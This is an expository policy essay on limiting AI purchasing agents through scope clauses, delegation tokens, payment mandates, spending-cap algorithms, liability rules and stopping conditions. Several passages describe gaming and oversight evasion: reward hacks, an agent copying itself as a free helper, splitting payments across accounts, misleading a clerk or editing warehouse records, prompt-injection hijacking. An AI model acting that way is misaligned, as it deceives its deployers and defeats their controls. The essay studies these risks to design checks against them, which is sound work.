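In the second test, the usual sawmills run out of ash and the agent finds a new supplier that has plenty. A human buyer with a deadline might have implied authority to use it. Under the clause, the system holds the order until a person decides whether to approve the supplier. The same wording could allow a riskier purchase if the approved list includes an online marketplace, because the agent could then buy from any of its thousands of sellers. The list should therefore name the business that sells the goods, not just the website.

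Finally, suppose the agent hires a price-searching agent for $30. Under section 3.15, a human buyer would be responsible to the company for a subagent's mistakes, but software cannot owe anyone compensation. Paragraph 5 forbids the arrangement unless the platform controls the helper, and the deployer remains responsible for both agents. The ordering form would reject the $30 purchase, because a price search is neither timber nor a fitting. The platform would have to block a free helper, such as a second copy the agent starts of itself, because the form would not detect a helper that involves no payment.

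### Turning the scope into permissions

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to check an agent's authority. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two. It should state what the agent may do, and either when the permission expires or how to check whether the user has revoked it. Payment mandates use a similar signed record for spending.

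When the furniture maker's agent visits the sawmill's website, the site could verify the signature and read the limit to single orders. This could also strengthen the furniture maker's legal position. Edison's company lost because the singers could not have known about the limit on its agent's authority. A sawmill that had read a token limiting the agent to single orders would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent could sign a year's contract. South and colleagues argue more generally that verifiable delegation reduces the need to rely on apparent authority. They also acknowledge that some limits may need the other party to enforce them, and a sawmill that wants the sale may not do so.

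South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which specifies which data and tools it may use. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list files, forms and accounts, but open-ended tasks are much harder to list. They therefore recommend relying mainly on resource limits and adding task limits in plain language as guidance. A user would describe the limits in ordinary words, an AI model would translate them into formal permissions, and the user would check the result before it took effect. In their example, the user gives an agent access to a project's folders but not to financial ones, and the model lists which folders that means.

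The translation can go wrong. If the furniture maker writes "our usual suppliers", the model might include one that the company dropped last year, and the manager might not notice. South and colleagues leave testing its reliability to future work. A regulator should treat the formal permissions as the evidence of what the deployer allowed, and require the deployer to correct them if they are wider than the written scope.

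The table sets out how much of the clause permissions could enforce.

| Paragraph | What a permission can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Product codes for timber and fittings | Oak that the workshop doesn't need |
| Permitted acts | Access to the quote, order and delivery forms only | A side deal in a form's comments box |
| Prohibited acts | An end date for each commitment | Conditions in the supplier's small print |
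| Incidental acts | A $50 allowance per order | A step that was not really necessary |
| Delegation | No access to hiring sites or to tools that start other agents | A supplier's assistant that agrees to do extra research |

Removing the comments box would close one gap but would also block some useful messages. Permissions can't be used to check whether the workshop needs the oak, so people will have to check the purpose by reading records afterward.

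### Gaps that better drafting will not close

Human agreements have the same weakness. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't provide for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for rotten peas, though it looks complete. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some facts at a reasonable cost. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it when more is known.

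Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the instructions people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Custom and law supply the missing terms in a human contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that could fill gaps in the same way. If the workshop flooded on Monday, a human buyer would know to stop Tuesday's delivery without a clause about floods. A modern language model would probably reach the same conclusion if told about the flood. But if the company judges an agent by the price it pays for oak, the agent may have a reason to interpret the missing term differently. In theory an AI agent shares its designer's goal, but once its stated objective differs from what people want, it can behave strategically to do well on that objective.

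Agency law usually relies on a human agent's fear of consequences to prevent this. Kolt explains that pay, dismissal and damages influence people because people care about money and reputation, and by default AI agents do not. Monitoring is also harder when an agent works faster than anyone can follow, and many failures result from incompetence, which a penalty would not cure. The duty in section 8.09 therefore has to fall on the deployer, who responds to fines.

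Agency law also does little to limit an agent's ambition. Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Kolt sees an overarching duty of loyalty as a way to handle gaps in instructions, but warns that an agent devoted to one user's goals can harm third parties. The agent that sends 2,400 requests for quotes is loyal to the furniture maker. It also stays within the permitted acts, since paragraph 2 allows it to request quotes and doesn't limit how many. The scope clause would therefore still need a price target alongside it.

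### How company law lost its scope clauses

British company law once required every company to state its purposes in an "objects clause", partly to protect investors and creditors. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's objects included making railway carriages, trading in timber and acting as "general contractors". Its directors bought the right to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. When the company backed out, Riche sued. In 1875 the House of Lords held in *Ashbury v Riche* that "general contractors" covered only work connected with mechanical engineering, so the contract was *ultra vires*, or beyond the company's powers, and void. The shareholders could not have ratified it, even unanimously.

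The rule was strict, but much of the loss fell on outsiders like Riche, and companies could avoid the rule by writing longer clauses. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), the House of Lords considered a rubber company whose objects ran to some 30 paragraphs. A final provision made each paragraph an independent object, so none limited another. The judges reluctantly accepted that these objects allowed the company to underwrite shares in an oil company, as it had done. Lord Wrenbury complained that such clauses confused "power with purpose". In the *Bell Houses* case of 1966, the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that let a company carry on any business its directors thought it could usefully combine with its existing ones. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them.

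The standard scope for AI agents could just as easily become "any lawful business task". A deployer loses nothing by writing a broad clause, but a narrow one risks a fine whenever the agent does something useful that the drafter forgot to include. Agent platforms would probably offer the broad wording as a default, much as company formation agents once sold ready-made objects clauses. Courts could do little about it, because an agent would rarely exceed such a broad scope.

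The furniture maker's clause avoids one of the old law's mistakes, since the penalty falls on the deployer and the supplier still gets paid. A rule could also refuse to recognise general words:

> The deployer shall name in the scope each kind of act the agent may perform and each kind of good or service it may buy. General words do not authorise any act. The deployer shall remove any permission the agent has not used for 90 days.

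European data-protection law similarly requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, and in 2013 the EU's data-protection regulators advised that "marketing purposes" would usually be too vague. A deployer could respond to such a requirement by listing 300 named acts, as the rubber company might have done. Removing unused permissions would shorten that list, although an agent could keep a permission by using it once a quarter.

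It would be more effective to discourage broad scopes with spending limits. A regulator could allow the full $120,000 a week only to agents with a narrow scope, and set a much lower cap for any agent that buys more than, say, five kinds of goods. The furniture maker would then have a reason to leave out office supplies and company cars. Someone other than the deployer should also have to approve changes to the scope. Charities in England and Wales still have meaningful objects, partly because their tax relief depends on them and partly because a charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent to change them. An ordinary company could widen its objects without approval from anyone who had a reason to refuse.

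## Capping spending through payment systems

Even with a narrow scope, the furniture maker's agent could spend too much on permitted goods. The company's draft lets the agent place orders of up to $5,000 without approval and commit up to $120,000 in any seven days. Payment companies could enforce both limits, because a card payment passes through several of them and most can refuse it before any money moves.

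### From the manager's approval to settlement

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is now developing it. The protocol relies on payment mandates, signed machine-readable records of what an agent may buy, for how much and until when. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a closed mandate authorises one finished basket at one price, while an open mandate sets limits within which the agent can choose the basket.

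Suppose the agent buys $4,800 of oak by card while the manager is at lunch. The table lists the steps the order goes through, from those in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* to settlement.

| Step | Who can refuse | Possible grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The manager reads the limits on a trusted screen and signs an open mandate | The manager | Any limit that looks wrong |
| The agent fills a basket and the sawmill signs it | The sawmill | Price or stock |
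| The agent signs a closed mandate for $4,800 | Ordinary software around the agent | Price, supplier, or an earlier order still pending |
| A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, issues a payment token | The credential provider or card network | Every payment limit, including a running total |
| The sawmill receives the token and a mandate for the goods | The sawmill | Goods or seller outside the mandate |
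| The sawmill's payment processor checks the token | The processor | A token issued for a different basket |
| The bank that issued the card authorises the payment | The bank | Its own card limits, fraud rules, or lack of funds |
| The money reaches the sawmill | Nobody | Only a refund or dispute can reverse it |

The credential provider is the best place for a cap because it sees the price, can keep a running total, and acts before the sawmill can charge anything. But AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles. A platform that supplies both the agent and the wallet would then be checking its own agent, much as Knight and Citigroup checked their own trades.

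The bank enters the process late and may know little about what the consumer authorised the agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has released a draft framework for agents' card payments that would give all three access to it.

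AP2 also lets the merchant or credential provider return an "unresolved constraint" error when an order does not clearly fit the mandate. The error brings a person back to approve the exact basket. An order above the approval threshold, such as one for $5,200, could go to the manager this way.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on checks outside the model. It accepts that an agent may make bad choices and aims to limit the worst-case loss. Like the trading rules, the mandate limits losses but does not limit how ambitiously the agent pursues its goals.

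### The fields in each design

An AP2 mandate can cap each payment, list the permitted payees and set an expiry time. It can also carry a budget, which AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines as a total for all payments under that mandate. The budget has no rolling period, so a 30-day mandate for the furniture maker would need about $514,000 to allow $120,000 a week, and the agent could spend all of it on the first morning. Setting the mandate's frequency to "weekly" would not help, because that spaces out individual payments and the agent places 40 orders a week.

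The units can also cause mistakes. AP2 defines the per-payment maximum as a whole number of cents, so $5,000 is written as 500,000, but its example maximum is 100.50 and its example budget is 1000.00. Software that confuses cents with dollars would set a cap a hundred times too high or too low. A legal rule should therefore state the currency and unit, and an inspector should test the cap with a real order.

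Writing a budget into a mandate doesn't guarantee that anyone enforces it. FARIGATE, a service that checks AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence limits in its evidence file but defers enforcing them to a later version.

The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, Visa's payment subsidiary, describes Visa's design. Each purchase instruction needs an expiry time and an amount above which the system declines the payment. The merchant field is optional and names only a "preferred" merchant, so a drafter shouldn't treat it as an approved-supplier list. Changing the spending limit requires a new record of how and when someone verified the cardholder, which makes it harder for an agent to raise its own cap. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, Visa also gives agents' purchases distinct identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them.

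Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, has two modes. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final purchase, and the authorisation lasts about 15 minutes. In autonomous mode, the user sets limits in a mandate that lasts between 24 hours and 30 days and contains the agent's digital key. The agent then signs each purchase with a credential that lasts about five minutes. Software can enforce limits on amount, payee and merchant, but a product's brand, colour or size is only "informational context". A mandate for "seasoned oak" would therefore not stop the agent from buying green oak from an approved sawmill within the spending limit. A separate draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, lists budgets and recurrence among *Verifiable Intent*'s payment limits.

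The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025, uses a narrower permission. Under its *Delegate payment* request, the payment company issues a token for one checkout with one merchant, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains that the token works only once. These restrictions limit the damage from a stolen token but do not cap the week's spending, because forty tokens at $5,000 each would let the agent spend $200,000.

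Some agents pay with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Coinbase offers a cap on each payment and a rolling cap over a chosen period. Dakota, a stablecoin payment company, offers both a shared budget and a separate budget for each payee. According to its documentation, customers often confuse the two. A $10,000 monthly cap per payee allows $30,000 a month across three payees, and adding a fourth raises the total to $40,000 even if the cap stays the same.

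| Design | Amount | Merchant | Expiry | Human presence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | `amount_range` | `allowed_payees` | `exp` | User signs the closed mandate; if absent, the agent signs it under an open one | `budget`, for the life of the mandate |
| Visa, through Cybersource | `declineThreshold` | `preferredMerchantName`, optional | `effectiveUntilTime` | `assuranceData` shows how and when someone verified the cardholder | None in a purchase instruction |
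| Mastercard | Amount range | Approved merchants and payees | 15 minutes, or 24 hours to 30 days | `cnf`, the agent's key, appears only if the user delegates | Budget |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | `max_amount` | `merchant_id` | `expires_at` | No field in the allowance | None, since each token works once |
| Coinbase | `maxAmountPerPayment` | `allowedPayees` | None in the spending controls | None in the spending controls | `maxCumulativeSpend`, rolling |

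These fields record whether someone approved a purchase, but can't show how carefully that person read it.

### An algorithm for the two caps

The furniture maker needs a per-order threshold and a rolling total that work together. Let *a* be the price of a new order, *C* the value of completed orders from the past seven days, and *H* the value of all pending orders, however old. The system can accept the order only if *C* + *H* + *a* is no more than $120,000. Whoever keeps the ledger of orders would follow these steps:

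1. Give each request a unique number. If the same request arrives again after a lost connection, return the first answer and do not count it twice.
2. Lock the ledger so that no other request can read or change it.
3. Add up *C*, *H* and *a*, and refuse the order if the sum exceeds $120,000.
4. Otherwise, record the order as pending, which reserves its price, and unlock the ledger.
5. If the price is above $5,000, wait for a manager's approval before sending the order, and cancel the reservation if the manager refuses.
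6. When the supplier answers, replace the reservation with the final price, or remove it if the supplier declined the order.

Checking only the seven days before each order is enough to cover every seven-day period. When the system accepted the last order in any such period, it added up the previous seven days, which included every earlier order in the period. This reasoning fails if the final price can exceed the reserved one, as it might with timber sold by weight. The system must therefore reserve the highest possible price or put any excess through the same check.

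Without the lock, two simultaneous requests could together exceed the cap. Suppose the total stands at $115,000 and the agent requests $4,800 of oak and $2,500 of hinges at the same moment. Both checks could start from $115,000 and pass, taking the total to $122,300. Under AP2, an agent "MUST" avoid signing overlapping mandates, but credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject them. The compulsory duty therefore falls on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. A legal rule should place it on the payment provider.

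Software for this already exists. runcycles' *cycles-ap2-python* reserves, commits or releases money around an AP2 payment to prevent double spending, and goodmeta's *agent-verifier* holds part of the budget until someone confirms or cancels the payment.

The standard needs to settle whether refunds restore the allowance. If every refund did, a $20,000 refund for last month's timber would let the agent spend $140,000 this week. An agent could also buy and return goods all week without reaching the cap. The simplest rule is that refunds restore nothing. This also matches the draft's wording, since the company still placed the order. But when a faulty delivery is replaced, both orders count against the allowance. AP2's budget rule adds each approved payment to the total and has no step for subtracting a refund.

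For example, at 10:00 on Thursday the agent might have $112,000 of completed orders from the past seven days and one pending order for $3,000.

| Time | Event | Result | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10:00 | Agent requests $4,800 of oak | Accepted | $119,800 |
| Thursday 10:00 | Agent requests $2,500 of hinges at the same moment | Refused, because the total would be $122,300 | $119,800 |
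| Thursday 14:00 | Supplier declines the pending $3,000 order | Reservation removed | $116,800 |
| Thursday 14:05 | Agent requests the hinges again | Accepted | $119,300 |
| Friday 08:00 | Orders worth $9,000 become seven days old | They leave the total | $110,300 |
| Friday 09:00 | Supplier refunds $4,000 for Monday's faulty oak | No change | $110,300 |
| Friday 09:10 | Agent requests $5,200 of screws | Reserved, then sent once a manager approves | $115,500 |

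A manager's approval lifts only the $5,000 threshold. If the agent had requested the screws on Thursday afternoon, the system would have rejected the request without sending it to anyone for approval.

Small differences in wording change which payments a limit allows. The wallet software Kova refuses a payment exactly equal to its limit, while AP2 accepts one, so a rule should say "up to and including $5,000". It also matters whether fees count toward the limit. Dakota counts a $100 payment with a $10 fee as $110, which stops a deployer from evading the limit by moving part of the price into a fee.

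Dakota resets its caps at calendar boundaries instead of using rolling periods. It correctly points out that a rolling 30-day cap could wrongly block a payment due on the 15th of every month, because some months are shorter than 30 days. But calendar caps again allow an agent to spend one full allowance just before a reset and another just after it, and a payment can fall in a different month depending on the time zone. A rolling cap is better for frequent orders of varying sizes.

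Dakota also found that cancelling a mandate and creating a new one gave the agent a fresh budget. It now lets customers amend the mandate and carry past spending forward. An agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit gets $11,000 more if the limit rises to $20,000. These details could go into a clause:

> The payment provider shall count each order towards the total for 168 hours after the agent submits it, and after that for as long as it remains pending. The provider shall check the total and reserve the full price in a single step, before authorising payment. A refund does not reduce the total. Replacing or renewing a mandate does not reset it.

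### The UK precedent for caps in a consent

British banks already enforce spending caps that customers set for another company's software. In a variable recurring payment, a customer lets an authorised company make a series of payments from their bank account within agreed limits. The Competition and Markets Authority required the largest banks to support these payments for "sweeping", moving money between a customer's own accounts, for example to avoid an overdraft. Regulators have since backed an industry scheme to extend variable recurring payments to household bills and other payments.

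The customer gives consent once, by logging in to the bank. The consent sets a maximum for each payment and for each period, such as a week or month, and can include an end date. Later payments need no new login, but the bank must refuse any that exceed the limits. The customer can withdraw the consent. This is close to an autonomous payment mandate, except that the bank holding the money enforces the cap.

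The periods are fixed, like Dakota's. Adding a daily cap of $30,000 to the weekly one would cut what the agent could spend in the two days around a reset from $240,000 to $60,000. The agent could still spend $210,000 in seven days by reaching the daily cap on the last four days of one week and the first three of the next. A consent also usually names one receiving account, so a company with six suppliers would need six consents, and nothing would cap their combined total.

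### Who pays when an agent overspends

A refused payment causes little loss. If the payment goes through, who bears the loss usually depends on whether the law treats it as authorised. For example, a shopper might give an agent access to a debit card, tell it in a chat to spend no more than $200, and find that it has bought a $900 coat.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, this exclusion covers a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, so the consumer is fully liable for those transfers.

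Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer refers to a "person", and software is not a person. A bank could treat the agent as the shopper's tool, so that the shopper initiated the transfer, or treat the platform as the person who received the card details. Either way, the shopper probably bears the loss, though they also received the coat the agent bought. Liability is less clear if a criminal took over the agent through prompt injection. The shopper could argue that the criminal initiated the transfer, and the bank could reply that it came through an agent the shopper had chosen to trust. If the transfer counts as unauthorised, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the loss owes no more than $50. Waiting longer can raise that to $500 or more.

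The furniture maker has a business account, so Regulation E doesn't apply. For bank transfers, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, generally lets a bank charge the company for a payment if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. But the bank must also have followed any written agreement or instruction that restricts which payments it may accept. A written limit of $5,000 per transfer could therefore shift the loss on a larger transfer to the bank, while the same limit in the agent's prompt would not. The bank can refuse the restriction.

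Under EU and UK law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with the payment provider. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Consumers can lose up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK when someone misuses their lost or stolen card, and more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A payment above the cap in a variable recurring payment consent falls outside what the customer agreed with the bank, so the customer has a strong case for a refund. A payment that broke only an instruction given in a chat would probably count as authorised.

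European rules also usually require strong customer authentication, which checks two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication must link the approval to a specific amount and payee. This works when a person approves the final basket but works poorly for an open mandate, where the price is still unknown. Worldpay, a payment processor, says its token service for the Agentic Commerce Protocol supports neither 3DS, the card industry's authentication system, nor exemptions from strong authentication.

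Under EU and UK law, a customer who authorised a merchant to collect an unspecified amount may be entitled to a refund within eight weeks if the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Larger businesses can agree to give up many of these protections. The UK treats very small businesses like consumers, but the furniture maker buys more than $5 million of materials a year and is too big to qualify.

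Recent changes deal more with fraud and payment procedures than with overspending. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on payment rules that would make providers cover losses if their fraud prevention was inadequate. These rules would help the victim of a hijacked agent more than the buyer of the $900 coat. British banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams since October 2024, but an agent's own mistake wouldn't count as one. The FCA's November 2026 expectations leave firms to weigh the liabilities themselves. Visa added requirements for agents' transactions to its rules in April, according to TinyFish's *the chargeback form has no box for this*.

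TinyFish also describes an agent that books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, although the agent has broken no limit. The AP2 mandates and receipts would show what the customer and the agent had signed. They would probably help the airline, because both AP2 and Mastercard's draft leave the rules for deciding disputes to others.

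### Budgets for computing and API calls

The same method can cap the resources an agent uses while it works, such as computing or calls to an API (a connection through which one program uses another). The cost of computing is known only afterwards, so the system has to reserve the highest possible cost before each call, then release what the agent did not spend.

Suppose a model charges $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) that it reads and $10 per million that it writes. An agent requests a call that reads 30,000 tokens, which costs $0.06. If the platform limits the answer to 20,000 tokens, writing can cost at most $0.20, so the system reserves $0.26. If the answer is only 4,000 tokens long, it costs $0.04, and the system releases the remaining $0.16. A call with no limit on the answer's length has no maximum cost, so the platform should refuse it. Dakota similarly rejects oversized inputs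 to its own payment assistant before spending anything on the model.

A computing budget can come closer to limiting an agent's ambition than a cap on purchases. The furniture maker's two test agents spent similar amounts on timber, but one used $1 of computing per order and the other used $20. A computing cap of $2 per order would hardly affect the first agent and would stop the second after about six quotes.

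The cap would weaken as computing became cheaper. If the price halved, $2 would buy about 12 quotes. A cap on tokens would avoid that problem, but a better model might do more with each token. A cap on API calls would have the same weakness as the cap on quotes, since one call can fetch a whole catalogue. The deployer could also run a model on its own computers, where no outside company meters usage. A drafter could set separate limits on dollars and calls and require the deployer to reconsider both whenever it changes the model.

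### What payment caps miss

Timber merchants often deliver first and send an invoice payable in 30 days. If the furniture maker's agent orders $300,000 of oak on those terms, a cap on card payments won't stop the order. The cap may block the payment a month later, but by then the workshop has the oak and owes the sawmill the money. The ordering form therefore has to enforce the $120,000 cap when the agent places an order, with the payment cap as a second check. Orders placed with a deposit also need this limit, since a $500 payment can commit the company to $50,000.

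An agent may also have access to payment methods that the card's cap does not cover, such as a card saved on a marketplace, store credit from earlier returns or a direct debit set up by the accounts department. Splitting purchases between them to stay under a limit would be a form of creative compliance. The company could also unintentionally lose track of which accounts the agent can use. The rule should require the deployer to list every account and payment method available to the agent and apply one shared spending limit to all of them.

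A cap on cryptocurrency spending must also account for assets with different values. In Coinbase's controls, a per-payment cap applies only to the asset it is set for, so if a company caps only a dollar stablecoin, its agent could make uncapped payments in another asset. To prevent this, the software can allow only one asset, or convert each payment to dollars and refuse any it cannot value. Neither method works if the agent can create another wallet outside the controlled system.

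Barter may involve no payment. The agent might offer a sawmill 20 finished tables for a truckload of walnut. A rule could count the market value of whatever the company gives or promises, but custom furniture has no obvious market price. The ordering system should therefore send such offers to a manager.

The hardest case is an agent that gains something valuable without making a payment. It could download every supplier's prices, write its own stock-management software, or persuade a sawmill to give it first refusal on next year's oak. Each could be worth more to the company than a week's timber. Limits on what the agent may hold would have to cover these gains, because there would be no transaction for a payment provider to refuse.

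## Setting time limits, completion criteria and stopping conditions

A time limit restricts what an agent can obtain even when it is free, such as a supplier's price list. The furniture maker's draft lets the agent run for 30 days, but a rule could measure time in any of four ways. Suppose the agent starts comparing hinge suppliers at 9:00 on Monday. It works for 20 minutes, waits until Wednesday morning for quotes, then works for another ten minutes. A human buyer would have needed about 15 hours for the same work.

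| Clock | What it measures | Reading for the hinges | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Calendar time from start to finish | 48 hours | Anyone who knows the dates |
| Running time | Time the software spends working | 30 minutes | The agent platform |
| Life of the permission | How long the agent's credentials work | 30 days | Whoever issued them |
| Human working time | How long a skilled person would take | About 15 hours | Nobody; someone has to estimate it |

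Elapsed time is the easiest measure to enforce. Running time measures effort better, but the rule must add up the time of every copy, or a deployer could run ten copies for an hour and report one hour. Permission often lasts longer than the task. This agent could keep ordering for another 28 days after Wednesday, so its permission should end when the task does, with 30 days as the maximum. Human working time best indicates the size of the agent's task.

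### Why 30 days allows more each year

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of their successful attempts, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from task length.

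The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

A full-time employee works about 170 hours in 30 days. If the doubling continues, the longest horizon will pass 170 hours in about September 2027. A 30-day limit written in early 2025 applied to agents that often failed at tasks that take a person a morning. By late 2027, the same limit could apply to an agent that can complete a project that would take a person a month. The agent would probably finish much sooner, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

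These figures come mainly from software work, so they don't transfer directly to buying timber. A horizon also describes a single connected task. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The furniture maker's 2,000 orders a year are likewise separate tasks, though planning a year's production around negotiations with every sawmill in the region might be one long task. A longer horizon lets an agent carry out bigger plans. The volume of its work needs a separate limit, such as a cap on orders or messages.

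Researchers dispute the exact horizons more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

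Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than a benchmark. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. A drafter should therefore not write a number of human hours into law, since the parties would dispute the estimate in every case. But a fixed 30-day limit would still become less restrictive as horizons grow, even if they grow more slowly.

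The term should depend on how fast suppliers and managers work. Shortening it as the horizon grows would not work, because a tenfold increase would cut 30 days to three, and a sawmill would still take two weeks to deliver. Separate caps on running time and on the number of actions should restrain a faster agent, and the deployer should review those caps whenever it changes the model.

### What makes a completion criterion usable

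Most one-off jobs should end when the agent has finished, before the time limit. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that software can check, but METR still has to look for "reward hacks", in which an agent passes the test without properly doing the task, and has several people review the suspicious runs. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when software scores it.

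Suppose an agent has to buy oak for a hotel's order of 200 chairs, which need 2,400 board feet. "Buy the oak for the hotel job" leaves the agent to decide how much is enough, and "at least 2,400 board feet" has no upper limit. "Between 2,400 and 2,600 board feet of oak that passes inspection" gives the agent a stopping point and allows for some waste. The deployer should set the range before the agent starts, and the agent should not be able to change it.

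The drafter must also decide whether the job is complete when the agent orders the oak or when the oak arrives. If ordering is enough, nobody may notice that a load is rotten. If the agent must wait for delivery, it keeps its power to buy for weeks after it has bought everything. Separate permissions for ordering and follow-up solve both problems. The power to order ends when suppliers have accepted orders for the full amount, and the power to chase deliveries and report faults ends when the warehouse signs for the wood. If an inspector rejects a load, a manager can restore the power to order for the missing quantity only.

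### An agent that is never quite sure

A fixed target may not be enough to make an agent stop. Bostrom describes an agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he adds that a reasonable agent would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, so an agent whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips should keep making more in case it has miscounted.

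The cost of checking determines when such an agent stops. Suppose the purchasing agent estimates a 10% chance that it ordered too few hinges, a mistake that would cost $2,500 if uncaught. If there is a shortfall, each independent check has a 90% chance of finding it.

| Check | Chance of a shortfall beforehand | What the check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $225 |
| Second | 1.1% | $25 |
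| Third | 0.11% | $2.50 |
| Fourth | 0.011% | $0.25 |

If each check costs $1, the agent stops after the third. If checks are free, it has no reason to stop.

One fix is a confidence threshold, such as telling the agent to stop when it is 99% sure, which would let it finish after two checks. But the threshold doesn't restrict how the agent becomes sure, and Bostrom warns that an extreme plan may also satisfy it. The agent could order ten times as many hinges, which would also make a shortfall very unlikely. An inspector also can't find out how confident the agent is except by asking it.

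An effort limit is easier to enforce. The platform could allow three checks, or ten minutes of running time after the last order, and then end the task even if the agent would keep checking. The agent may use its whole allowance every time and still get an order wrong, so someone has to be ready to correct it later.

The third fix is to have someone other than the agent decide when the task is complete. If the task ends when a warehouse clerk counts the hinges and signs for them, the agent's doubts no longer affect when it stops. However, the agent then has a reason to influence the clerk. It might send a misleading delivery note, or record the hinges as received if it can edit the warehouse system. The rule should deny the agent access to that record. A legal standard could combine the clerk's signature with a limit on the agent's effort, since an inspector can verify both.

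### Tasks that never finish

Keeping the workshop supplied has no completion criterion. Making a goal measurable doesn't solve this. The Australian Signals Directorate gives "minimise downtime for this server" as an example of a measurable goal for an agent, but any downtime above zero would leave that goal unfinished.

"Never run out of oak" has the same defect as the million paperclips. Suppose the workshop uses about 1,000 board feet a week and deliveries take two weeks. If two-week demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 283 board feet, a reserve of about 660 board feet prevents a shortage 99% of the time. Reaching 99.9% takes about 870, and 99.99% about 1,050. No reserve can guarantee that the oak never runs out. These increases are modest, but they would be much larger if the agent also guarded against strikes, storms and sawmill fires.

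The drafter can divide the standing task into jobs that finish. Stock managers often set two levels, one that triggers an order and a maximum that the order may not take stock above. The furniture maker might set these at 3,000 and 5,000 board feet. When the oak in the warehouse plus the oak on order falls to 3,000, the system starts the agent, which orders 2,000 and stops. At normal usage, this would happen about once a fortnight. The total must include oak on order, because otherwise an agent that checked the warehouse daily would place another order every day until the first delivery arrived.

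This method limits how much the agent tries to achieve as well as how much it spends, because the agent has nothing left to do once the total reaches 5,000. If the agent can revise the levels, its job becomes open-ended again, so a manager should set them and record why.

### Six reasons to stop

An agent also has to stop when something goes wrong. The table lists possible stopping conditions for the furniture maker. A real deployer would have to justify the figures.

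| Condition | Test | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The warehouse has signed for the goods on the task's list | The ordering system | The permission ends |
| Expiry | 30 days have passed since a manager signed | The platform's clock | The permission ends |
| Exhausted budget | The next step would exceed the spending or computing cap | The payment provider and the platform | The agent pauses until it has budget again |
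| Lack of progress | Two hours of running time without a new quote, order or delivery | The platform | The agent pauses and a manager looks |
| Anomaly | More than ten orders in an hour, double the last price paid, or a new delivery address | The ordering system | The agent pauses and a manager looks |
| Revocation | A manager or regulator withdraws the permission | The platform, before every action | The permission ends immediately |

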